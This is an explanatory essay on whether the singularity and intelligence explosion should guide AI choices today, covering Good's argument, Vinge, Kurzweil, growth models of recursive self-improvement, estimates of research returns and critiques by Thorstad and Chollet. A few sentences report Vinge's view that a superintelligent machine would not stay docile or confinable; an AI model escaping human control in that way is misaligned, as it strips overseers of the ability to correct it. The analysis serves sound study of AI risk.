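# Should the Singularity and the Intelligence Explosion Guide Choices About AI Today?

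## What the singularity and the intelligence explosion are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which machines surpass human minds by so much that human affairs can no longer continue as before. In an intelligence explosion, which many writers expect to lead there, AI systems good at building AI would build better ones, which would build better ones still, until the people who started the process could no longer control it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines the explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, ask governments to start preparing for one.

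That kind of backing is recent. When the philosopher David Chalmers wrote *The Singularity* (2010), most of the discussion was still in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. The idea is about as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

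People use the terms "singularity" and "intelligence explosion" for several claims supported by different evidence, so whether these ideas should guide choices about AI today depends on which claim a person means.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, argued several times that an intelligence explosion was coming. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" as soon as people could use a machine to design a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. Engineers would begin with a machine that had no more innate intelligence than a small lizard, spend far more to reach the level of a human baby, and then a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to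 design a larger and more economical successor. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than in any science before. He guessed that the date would be 1978.

The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
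2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 3 more or less follows from the first two. People built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine that is better at design than people should be able to build something better than itself, and its successor should be able to do the same. Chalmers reconstructs the argument this way and derives an endless series of machines, each smarter than the one that built it.

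Step 4 does not follow, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little. In an example from Chalmers, a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continues forever, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond the starting point. If every generation gains a full 10%, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as capable as the start. Good's first three steps hold in both cases, but only the second satisfies the assumption that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Later writers have put versions of it into equations. In 1962, Good himself conceded that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, though he thought it "odds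 on" that no such ceiling exists. He may have been right, but "unquestionably" is too strong a word for a claim that rests on a judgment of probability.

The argument also has two smaller gaps. The first is that the four steps don't specify how long a generation takes. If each machine needed thirty years to design the next, the result would not look like an explosion. The second is that "10% more intelligence" assumes a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers admits that the argument fails on some scales, and offers a version that doesn't refer to intelligence at all. It requires only one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and other capacities that increase with it. How many would increase is an open question. An explosion in programming ability might greatly improve the ability to calculate but leave wisdom roughly unchanged.

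### Three claims under one name

*The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper written for a NASA symposium by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. Vinge thought that von Neumann had still been speaking of ordinary technical progress. Vinge's singularity was a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Its essential feature was superhuman intelligence, which could arise in any of four ways: a computer that "wakes up", a large computer network that wakes up together with its users, a computer interface so intimate that its user counts as superhuman, or a biological improvement of the brain. Vinge expected the event between 2005 and 2030, judging mainly by the steady growth of computer hardware.

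Vinge also quotes Good's condition, which Chalmers leaves out. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge did not expect it to be docile, and thought it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the term "singularity" with the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes the Singularity as a period, rather than a single event, in which technical change is so fast and deep that it permanently alters human life. Kurzweil bases this on the "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each technology supplies tools for making the next, so the pace of innovation doubles about every decade. The twenty-first century would then see about twenty thousand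 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Kurzweil predicts that machines will pass for human in conversation by the end of the 2020s, and that people will keep up by merging with them. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, notes that Kurzweil thinks this trend makes the Singularity inevitable, not just likely.

Kurzweil's accelerating progress, Vinge's limit on prediction and Good's self-improving machines are different ideas. In a 2007 post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people mashed them into "Singularity paste". He separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

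Accelerating change is the claim that new technology helps produce more technology, so progress speeds up. Its strong form adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. The event-horizon claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong form adds that nobody can foresee that future at all, because predicting what such a mind will do would take an equally capable mind. The intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which smarter minds make still smarter minds. In its strong form, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets a physical limit. Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong forms tend to contradict one another.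 For example, anyone who extends today's chip-speed curve to predict the year 2099 assumes both that the future is predictable and that smarter designers will not change the curve.

Any one of the three claims could be true while the other two are false. Chips, drugs and batteries could improve at an ever faster but fairly regular pace for a century without any machine outthinking the best engineers. Change would accelerate, but there would be no superhuman mind to make the future unpredictable and no feedback loop that could run away. Alternatively, progress could slow to a crawl, and late in the century biologists could produce one superhuman mind that proves unable to make a better one. Nobody could tell what it would do next, but there would be no acceleration or intelligence explosion. Or progress could stay flat for decades until a program starts to improve itself and surpasses every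 human expert within months. If its owners then held it to tasks of their choosing, and economists could forecast its effects about as well as they forecast anything else, there would be an explosion with no long acceleration before it and no event horizon after it. Vinge would have dismissed this last case because he thought confinement was impractical, but that claim needs a separate argument, since it does not follow from the existence of a feedback loop.

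Evidence for one of the three is therefore not necessarily evidence for the others. Even if Kurzweil's charts of historical milestones are sound, they do not show whether AI research would have the proportionality that Good's argument needs. Similarly, a measured feedback loop inside an AI company would not show that forecasting is hopeless.

### Terms that people run together

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, and some economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. In an early argument by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes, thinking machines double their speed after two years of work, then after one more year, then after another six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, and the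 philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anybody in the field expects a real quantity to follow such a curve all the way to infinity. Finite growth would still matter if it produced years of progress in months.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Definitions differ on how much of the work AI must do. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, the term means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, a stage the company had not reached and did not regard as inevitable. Ord uses the term for everything from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement is already under way by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's,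 so people who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether it has begun. The broader definition is safer because it does not assume the outcome. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) reasonably asks what the "self" is, since the loop of 2026 runs through a company, in which people and older models together produce the code and experiments for a new model.

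Automation of AI research means that AI systems do some or all of the work of the people who develop AI. Partial automation has already begun. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Automation contributes to the loop but is not the same thing, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far are smaller than an explosion would need. They concentrate on a software-driven explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* also describes two slower kinds. One requires AI to improve chip technology as well. The other requires it to improve chip production too, which has the longest lags because it involves building factories.

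Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which affects how much warning people get. Estimates vary widely, even among people who accept the basic argument. Vinge wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event. Chalmers allowed decades for each step past the human level, which he deliberately chose as a cautious figure, but he thought years was not unreasonable. A takeoff could also be fast without a self-improvement loop if human researchers stumbled on one very large improvement.

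Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. Brundage (2015), reviewing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, gives much the same definition. Chalmers's definition is stricter, requiring a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Superintelligence is a level of ability, while an intelligence explosion is a process, and either could occur without the other. People might reach superintelligence through fifty years of steady work, and an explosion might compress five years of progress into five months and then stall well below superintelligence.

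### Forecast, contingency and frame

Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars to spend on AI. It could pay for audits of hiring software that wrongly rejects qualified people. These rejections are a present harm, meaning damage that AI already does or is about to do. Or it could pay for research on how to keep control of systems much smarter than their makers. The intelligence explosion might play three different roles in this decision.

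The intelligence explosion might serve as a forecast to plan on. The foundation would then take an approximate date as given and arrange its spending around it, for example by dropping a ten-year scheme to train auditors because it expects the explosion to come first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites one such forecast, a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Planning of this kind needs a high probability and a fairly narrow range of dates, and older forecasts have done badly. Good's date of 1978 passed, and so did his later estimate, the end of the twentieth century. Chalmers records that Yudkowsky in 1996 expected a singularity by 2021, an estimate Yudkowsky later disowned. Forecasters in 2026 have far better evidence than any of these had, so the record is weak grounds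 for dismissing them, but it does give the foundation reason to ask what it would lose if the date slipped by fifteen years.

The explosion might instead be something to insure against. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. It makes sense if the chance of a fire is not negligible, they could not bear the loss, they can afford the premium, and the policy would actually pay. Chalmers reasoned this way in 2010. He doubted that human-level AI would arrive within three decades, but argued that "even a small chance" of a singularity made it worth asking how to influence the result. Chan and colleagues think the danger is much nearer, but they make the same kind of argument. They say that the evidence is preliminary, the stakes are very high, and some preparations take too long to leave until the acceleration has begun. A foundation that agreed might spend two million dollars on tracking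 how far AI companies have automated their own research, and most of the rest on the hiring audits.

The explosion might instead be used as a frame for ranking every other concern. This singularity framing treats a coming intelligence explosion as the central fact about the future and assumes that ordinary forecasts fail beyond it. A foundation that adopted it would judge the hiring audits only by whether they made the explosion go better, and would probably cancel them. Kurzweil wrote that truly understanding the Singularity changes one's view of life in general, and he called a person who has taken this in a "singularitarian". The framing needs much more support than the insurance does. The explosion must be likely enough and large enough to outweigh everything else, and what people do now must be able to change how it turns out.

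Even then, the frame would establish only how much the explosion matters, not what to do about it. For example, Good's 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good put the machine above every other concern and concluded that people should build it quickly.

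## How a self-improvement loop could accelerate progress

Good's argument leaves out how much each machine improves on the last and how long the improvement takes. Growth equations must include both, and they reduce the question to a few numbers.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

In 1985, the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI researcher Solomonoff (1985) assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, and asked what would happen once machines could do their work. Once machines had doubled the research community, computing power per dollar would double in two years instead of four. The same money would then buy still more machine researchers, who would shorten the doubling time again.

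Ord simplifies the model further. In his version, machines do all the research and run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of their speed halves the time the next one takes. If the first doubling takes two years, the result is the four-year series from Yudkowsky's later argument. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 4, because each term adds half of the remaining distance to 4.

In Solomonoff's own version, the date when the computer science community's capacity reaches infinity depends on annual spending on machines. It takes about four and a half years if each year's budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal in capacity to all human computer scientists. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, more than 21. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped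 being valid. But he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely.

The weak point is the assumption that a given amount of research always brings the same percentage gain. Solomonoff admitted that, beyond the technologies already in sight, he took this on faith, based on past performance. In many fields, each further gain has taken more research than the one before.

### The standard equation

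Economists who study innovation have an equation that allows for this. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in the following form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. One way to measure A is by efficiency. If this year's methods match last year's results with a third of the computation, A has tripled by that measure. E is the amount of effective research labour.

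The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

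growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, a laboratory that has doubled A without hiring anyone now improves its software at half the former percentage rate.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If E grows by 20% a year, the growth rate of A eventually settles at r times 20%, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is 1.5, software would then keep improving by 30% a year.

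Full automation of AI research changes where E comes from. Chan and colleagues estimate the possible size of an AI workforce by division. OpenAI has enough chips to generate around ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). A model uses about half a million of them on a task that would take a researcher one working day. The chips could therefore do the work of some 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If better software then halves the computation needed for each task, the same chips can do the work of 40 million. So E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Putting kA in place of E gives:

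growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything now depends on the sign of λ−β:

- If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises. Software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If λ equals β, r is exactly 1 and the growth rate stays constant.
- If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises with A. Each doubling is shorter than the last by the same factor, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

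In Ord's version of Solomonoff's model λ−β is 1, so every doubling of A doubles the growth rate.

These papers don't all use r for the same quantity. Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β, while Ord uses it for 1+λ−β, the power of A in the full equation. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ a good deal. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the first is 2.0 and the second is 1.3. From here on, r means λ/β.

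*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition without either exponent. Progress accelerates if a 1% rise in A raises the output of new improvements by more than 1%, with human labour, chips and other outside inputs held fixed. The paper calls this self-sustaining acceleration. In its model, the loop runs from software efficiency to AI capability and back to research. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link, such as capable models that are of little use in research, is enough to make the whole loop weak.

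### A worked example

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Since λ−β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. The table also gives a case with λ half as large, where r is 0.69 and each doubling takes about 24% longer than the last.

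| Doubling of A | r = 1.39: length (months) | r = 1.39: total so far | r = 0.69: length (months) | r = 0.69: total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 36.2 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 25.1 | 111.1 |

In the first case, after about 17 months software is improving ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. In the second case, there are three doublings in the same 17 months, and the ninth is not complete until more than nine years from the start.

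The first case also reaches infinity, after about 19 months. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, all of them together take 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.76) months. The tenfold speed-up comes only two months before the model breaks down. Changing λ and β would not avoid this, because in any model of this form the time left before infinity is inversely proportional to the growth rate. A tenfold speed-up therefore always comes after 90% of the time to infinity has passed.

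That is a reason for caution about the 17 months, though a weaker one than it may seem. When speed reaches tenfold, A is only about 360 times its starting value, and a curve that fails at infinity can still fit well up to that height. Ord similarly argues that models of this kind may hold for a short time but over a very large range of capabilities. The estimate depends more on whether software could improve a few hundredfold on the same chips, which the equation simply assumes.

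A more specific problem is that λ is set at 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β were 0.72, r would be unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. Whether progress accelerates depends on r, but how quickly depends on λ−β, and the evidence for each exponent on its own is poor.

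Both cases in the table start from today's pace, which leaves out any jump when the AI workforce first arrives. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers, while the AI workforce estimated above numbers in the millions. Suppose that automation multiplies effective research labour by a hundred overnight, with λ at only 0.5 and β still at 1.01. Progress becomes ten times as fast. It then slows, because r is about 0.5, and returns to today's pace after six and a half doublings. Those doublings take a little under a year, compared with almost two and a half years at today's pace. A large burst of progress is therefore possible even when r is below 1 and the acceleration cannot sustain itself.

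### How much anyone knows about r

The numbers in the example come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill compared growth in research effort with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

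The uncertainty extends well below it. For language models, the 90% credible interval, which has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right, is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. The second case in the table, where r is 0.69, falls within the widest of these intervals.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came from computer vision. For the output side they had only an average growth rate, so they assumed that software improved at a constant pace. These errors may not all bias the estimates in the same direction. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside the companies, so counting all of it could raise r. But Chan and colleagues note that chips became far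 more plentiful over the same years, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. Ho and Whitfill's own rough correction for limited computing power would put every estimate below 1.

It is also unclear how to count an AI workforce. The step E = kA treats a better system as if it were just more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this would mean enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. Ord calls the result of counting this way a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming smarter. Chan and colleagues also suggest that gains in ability may count for more than the equation allows, which would mean a higher r. Ho and Whitfill see the same problem but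 are less sure whether correcting it would raise or lower r, because intelligence, however measured, has plausibly risen much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

r also doesn't have to stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might cause a "growth spurt" that ends. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half of the computing cost, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress speeds up at first. But even if AI makes that process free, the total cost falls only by half, and any further reduction has to come from the other process.

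### What Ord's correction changes

The standard equation includes no minimum time, so with enough researchers, any amount of progress can happen in any interval. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible because even unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and so could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Ord examines the mathematics when the loop takes time.

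The first result is that accelerating growth does not have to end in a singularity, even in a continuous model. In the worked example, each doubling of A *multiplied* the growth rate by a fixed factor. If each doubling instead *adds* a fixed amount to the growth rate, the equation is dA/dt = A log A, and successive doublings take roughly 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on of the time the first one took. The sum of these times has no upper limit, so A is finite at every date, although it eventually outgrows every exponential curve. Growth of this kind could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose. Ord concedes that the conditions are narrow and would no longer hold if ideas were slightly harder to find.

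The conditions for avoiding a singularity become much less narrow once improvement happens in steps. One AI system has to exist before it can help to build the next, and Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so A cannot reach infinity by then, however large the individual gains are.

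The doubling time can shrink toward zero without producing a singularity. Suppose that a new system arrives every three months and that its score is the square of the previous system's score, giving 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. The first step is one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the average time per doubling falls from three months to six weeks, then three weeks, then about eleven days. These times halve as in Solomonoff's series, but there is no singularity because each generation still takes three months. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the related point that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

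Ord proves that such a stepwise process leads to a singularity if and only if it meets two conditions. The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. Times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the first condition, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not. If the times shrink fast enough, adding the same small amount each generation is sufficient, but even very large gains can't make up for times that shrink too slowly.

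An infinity may not mean much, depending on the measure. For example, if a system stops making errors on a set of tasks, its average time between errors goes to infinity, but this only means that its reliability on those tasks has reached 100%.

In practice, generation time includes training runs, which can take three months or more at the frontier. In the worked example, the third doubling already takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about 16 days. These times are still possible because one new model can deliver several doublings at once, but the smooth curve cannot be right in detail.

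The effect on the tenfold speed-up is smaller than one might expect. Suppose the pace of research starts at one doubling per 4.5 months and changes only when a new model arrives, every three months. With the same λ and β, the pace is 1.2 times today's after the first new model, 2.8 times after the fourth and ten times after the sixth, which arrives at month 18. The pace no longer becomes infinite at month 19. But the eighth model would have to be more than a trillion times better than the seventh, so some other limit would have to stop the process.

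How short generation times could become is an open question. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the runs themselves could get steadily shorter. This is plausible up to a point, but a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish a run sooner cannot also use it to train a more capable model. Chan and colleagues mention that developers could also avoid the wait for a new training run by continuing to improve an existing model after its main run. Ord accepts that some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software tools around itself, but expects their gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. A new chipmaking technology, by contrast, can take decades to develop.

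Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, and he sketches an explosion in phases. In the first, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. In the second, AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate climbs. Only this phase would be faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again if each turn of the loop still brings the same percentage gain, but machines now drive it at a much higher rate. Eventually A levels off as it approaches some ceiling, perhaps far below the limits of possible intelligence.

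Someone in the second phase could not tell from the growth figures alone how it would end. Ord shows that if a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would stay finite forever. Anyone using the standard equation would take the same figures as a sign of a coming singularity.

The correction makes a mathematical singularity unlikely, but progress could still be very fast. In Ord's simplest case, automation makes AI research ten times as fast and then never accelerates it again. There is no singularity or self-sustaining acceleration, but each year brings what would otherwise have been a decade of progress.

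## Whether the growth assumptions hold

Growth equations produce dates from assumptions but provide no evidence for those assumptions. Philosophers argued about the assumptions long before anyone had data to test them. The two leading defences of the idea of an intelligence explosion are Chalmers's 2010 paper and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### What Chalmers and Bostrom assume

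Chalmers argues that once human-level AI exists, smarter and then far smarter AI will follow, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also considers obstacles that would remain even if everyone wanted an explosion. Minds far above the human level may be impossible, or people may be unable to build the first one. Each improvement may lead to a smaller one, or machines may get better at designing machines without getting better at much else.

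The argument depends on the proportionality thesis to rule out shrinking improvements. Chalmers supports the thesis mainly with one comparison, in which a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024) makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. First, the comparison comes from the very start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the proportion would hold through many rounds of improvement. Second, it moves from intelligence to design ability, although many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Chalmers could speak only of design ability, but then Turing's machines would need some design ability of their own, and Thorstad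 doubts that they had any. Both objections succeed, but they show only that the thesis is unsupported, not that it is false.

Bostrom divides the problem in two:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance, the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence, falls as a machine's intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by one further unit. He calls the design effort that goes into a system, weighted by its quality, optimization power. If optimization power is proportional to the machine's intelligence but recalcitrance is constant, growth is only exponential. In his worked example, outside engineers double a system's ability every 18 months. Once the system contributes as much effort as they do, its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the curve reaches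 infinity 18 months after the system matches the engineers.

Falling recalcitrance is therefore the key premise. In the standard equation, it amounts to setting β to 0, which Solomonoff assumed without evidence. As evidence, Bostrom combines Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, with software advances, and treats this progress as the result of roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

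Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Engineers could streamline the first computer copy of a human brain, feed a system a whole library, or give it more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these could happen but sees no reason to expect them to keep bringing large gains. Bostrom also suggests that one missing software insight might be enough, which Thorstad fairly calls a restatement of the hope. But Bostrom assumed more than he needed to, because acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ, the exponent for extra researchers, not that it be 0.

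### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins his own case against the growth claims by arguing that they need very strong evidence. He considers it improbable, before looking at any evidence, that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. Fast growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

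This is right about the hypothesis as Thorstad states it, but Chan and colleagues defend a much smaller claim, that AI might compress years of progress into months. The tenfold speed-up in the worked example needs a gain of about 360-fold, which has a precedent. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Achieving the 360-fold gain in 17 months with no new chips would be extraordinary. Advocates of an explosion still have to argue that this could happen, but not that machines will exceed people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice.

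### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back, so the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

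Even if all of this is true, progress can still accelerate if an AI laboratory gains automated researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. Moore's law is one of Thorstad's prime examples of declining research productivity. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with roughly five doublings of output, so r, the returns to research effort, was about 5. If chips could have done the work of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. This figure is too high for a loop that adds only labour, since, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and his co-authors also count spending on equipment. But it shows that research productivity can fall a great deal even when r is far above 1.

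The reply therefore succeeds against the general argument, but it doesn't show that r is above 1 for AI software, where the estimates are much closer to 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns from more efficient use of chips at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

### Does intelligence lag behind its inputs?

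Another of Thorstad's reasons is that enormous increases in computing power have produced only modest increases in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil. In each field, performance rose only linearly while computing power rose exponentially. If intelligence responds to computing power in the same way, computing power would have to grow faster than exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

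Whether progress runs "in a straight line" depends on the scale, though. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 about a hundred to one, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited defenders to name a plausible measure of performance that has grown exponentially. One candidate now is the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. In the figures that *Efficiency vs Capability* uses, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. But it measures software and research work, not intelligence in general, and the computing power behind this growth also grew exponentially.

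The better reply is that acceleration doesn't depend on how ability is measured. In the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, ability is only a link between better software and more research. On a scale where ability rises more slowly, each point corresponds to more research, so the loop is as strong as before. Slow growth in "intelligence" is therefore not a separate obstacle, because any real difficulty it reflects is already included in the strength of the loop.

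### Physical limits

Thorstad also uses Moore's law as an example of growth meeting physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely creates heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. No process of improvement can escape such limits forever.

A software-driven explosion would not need smaller transistors, but software has limits too. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve only twofold. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, argues that returns should fall as software approaches the most intelligence that a given amount of computing power can support, but could stay high for a while if today's systems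 are far from that point. Nobody knows how far away they are, so although physical limits guarantee that an explosion would end, they are little help in predicting when.

### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's remaining reason is the most serious because it could apply early. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster overall. Thorstad concludes that even one bottleneck could stop an intelligence explosion.

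One possible reply, using his own figure, is that a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be an explosion. A bottleneck limits the speed-up, but whether that matters depends on how high the limit is.

In the 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that factors outside a machine limit how intelligent it can become. He held that intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a set of problems, so improving the brain alone cannot raise it without limit. People also do most of their thinking with language, tools and institutions that others built. Chollet therefore argued that no single person could design a mind smarter than a human's. He thought civilization might do so over generations, but it already improves itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

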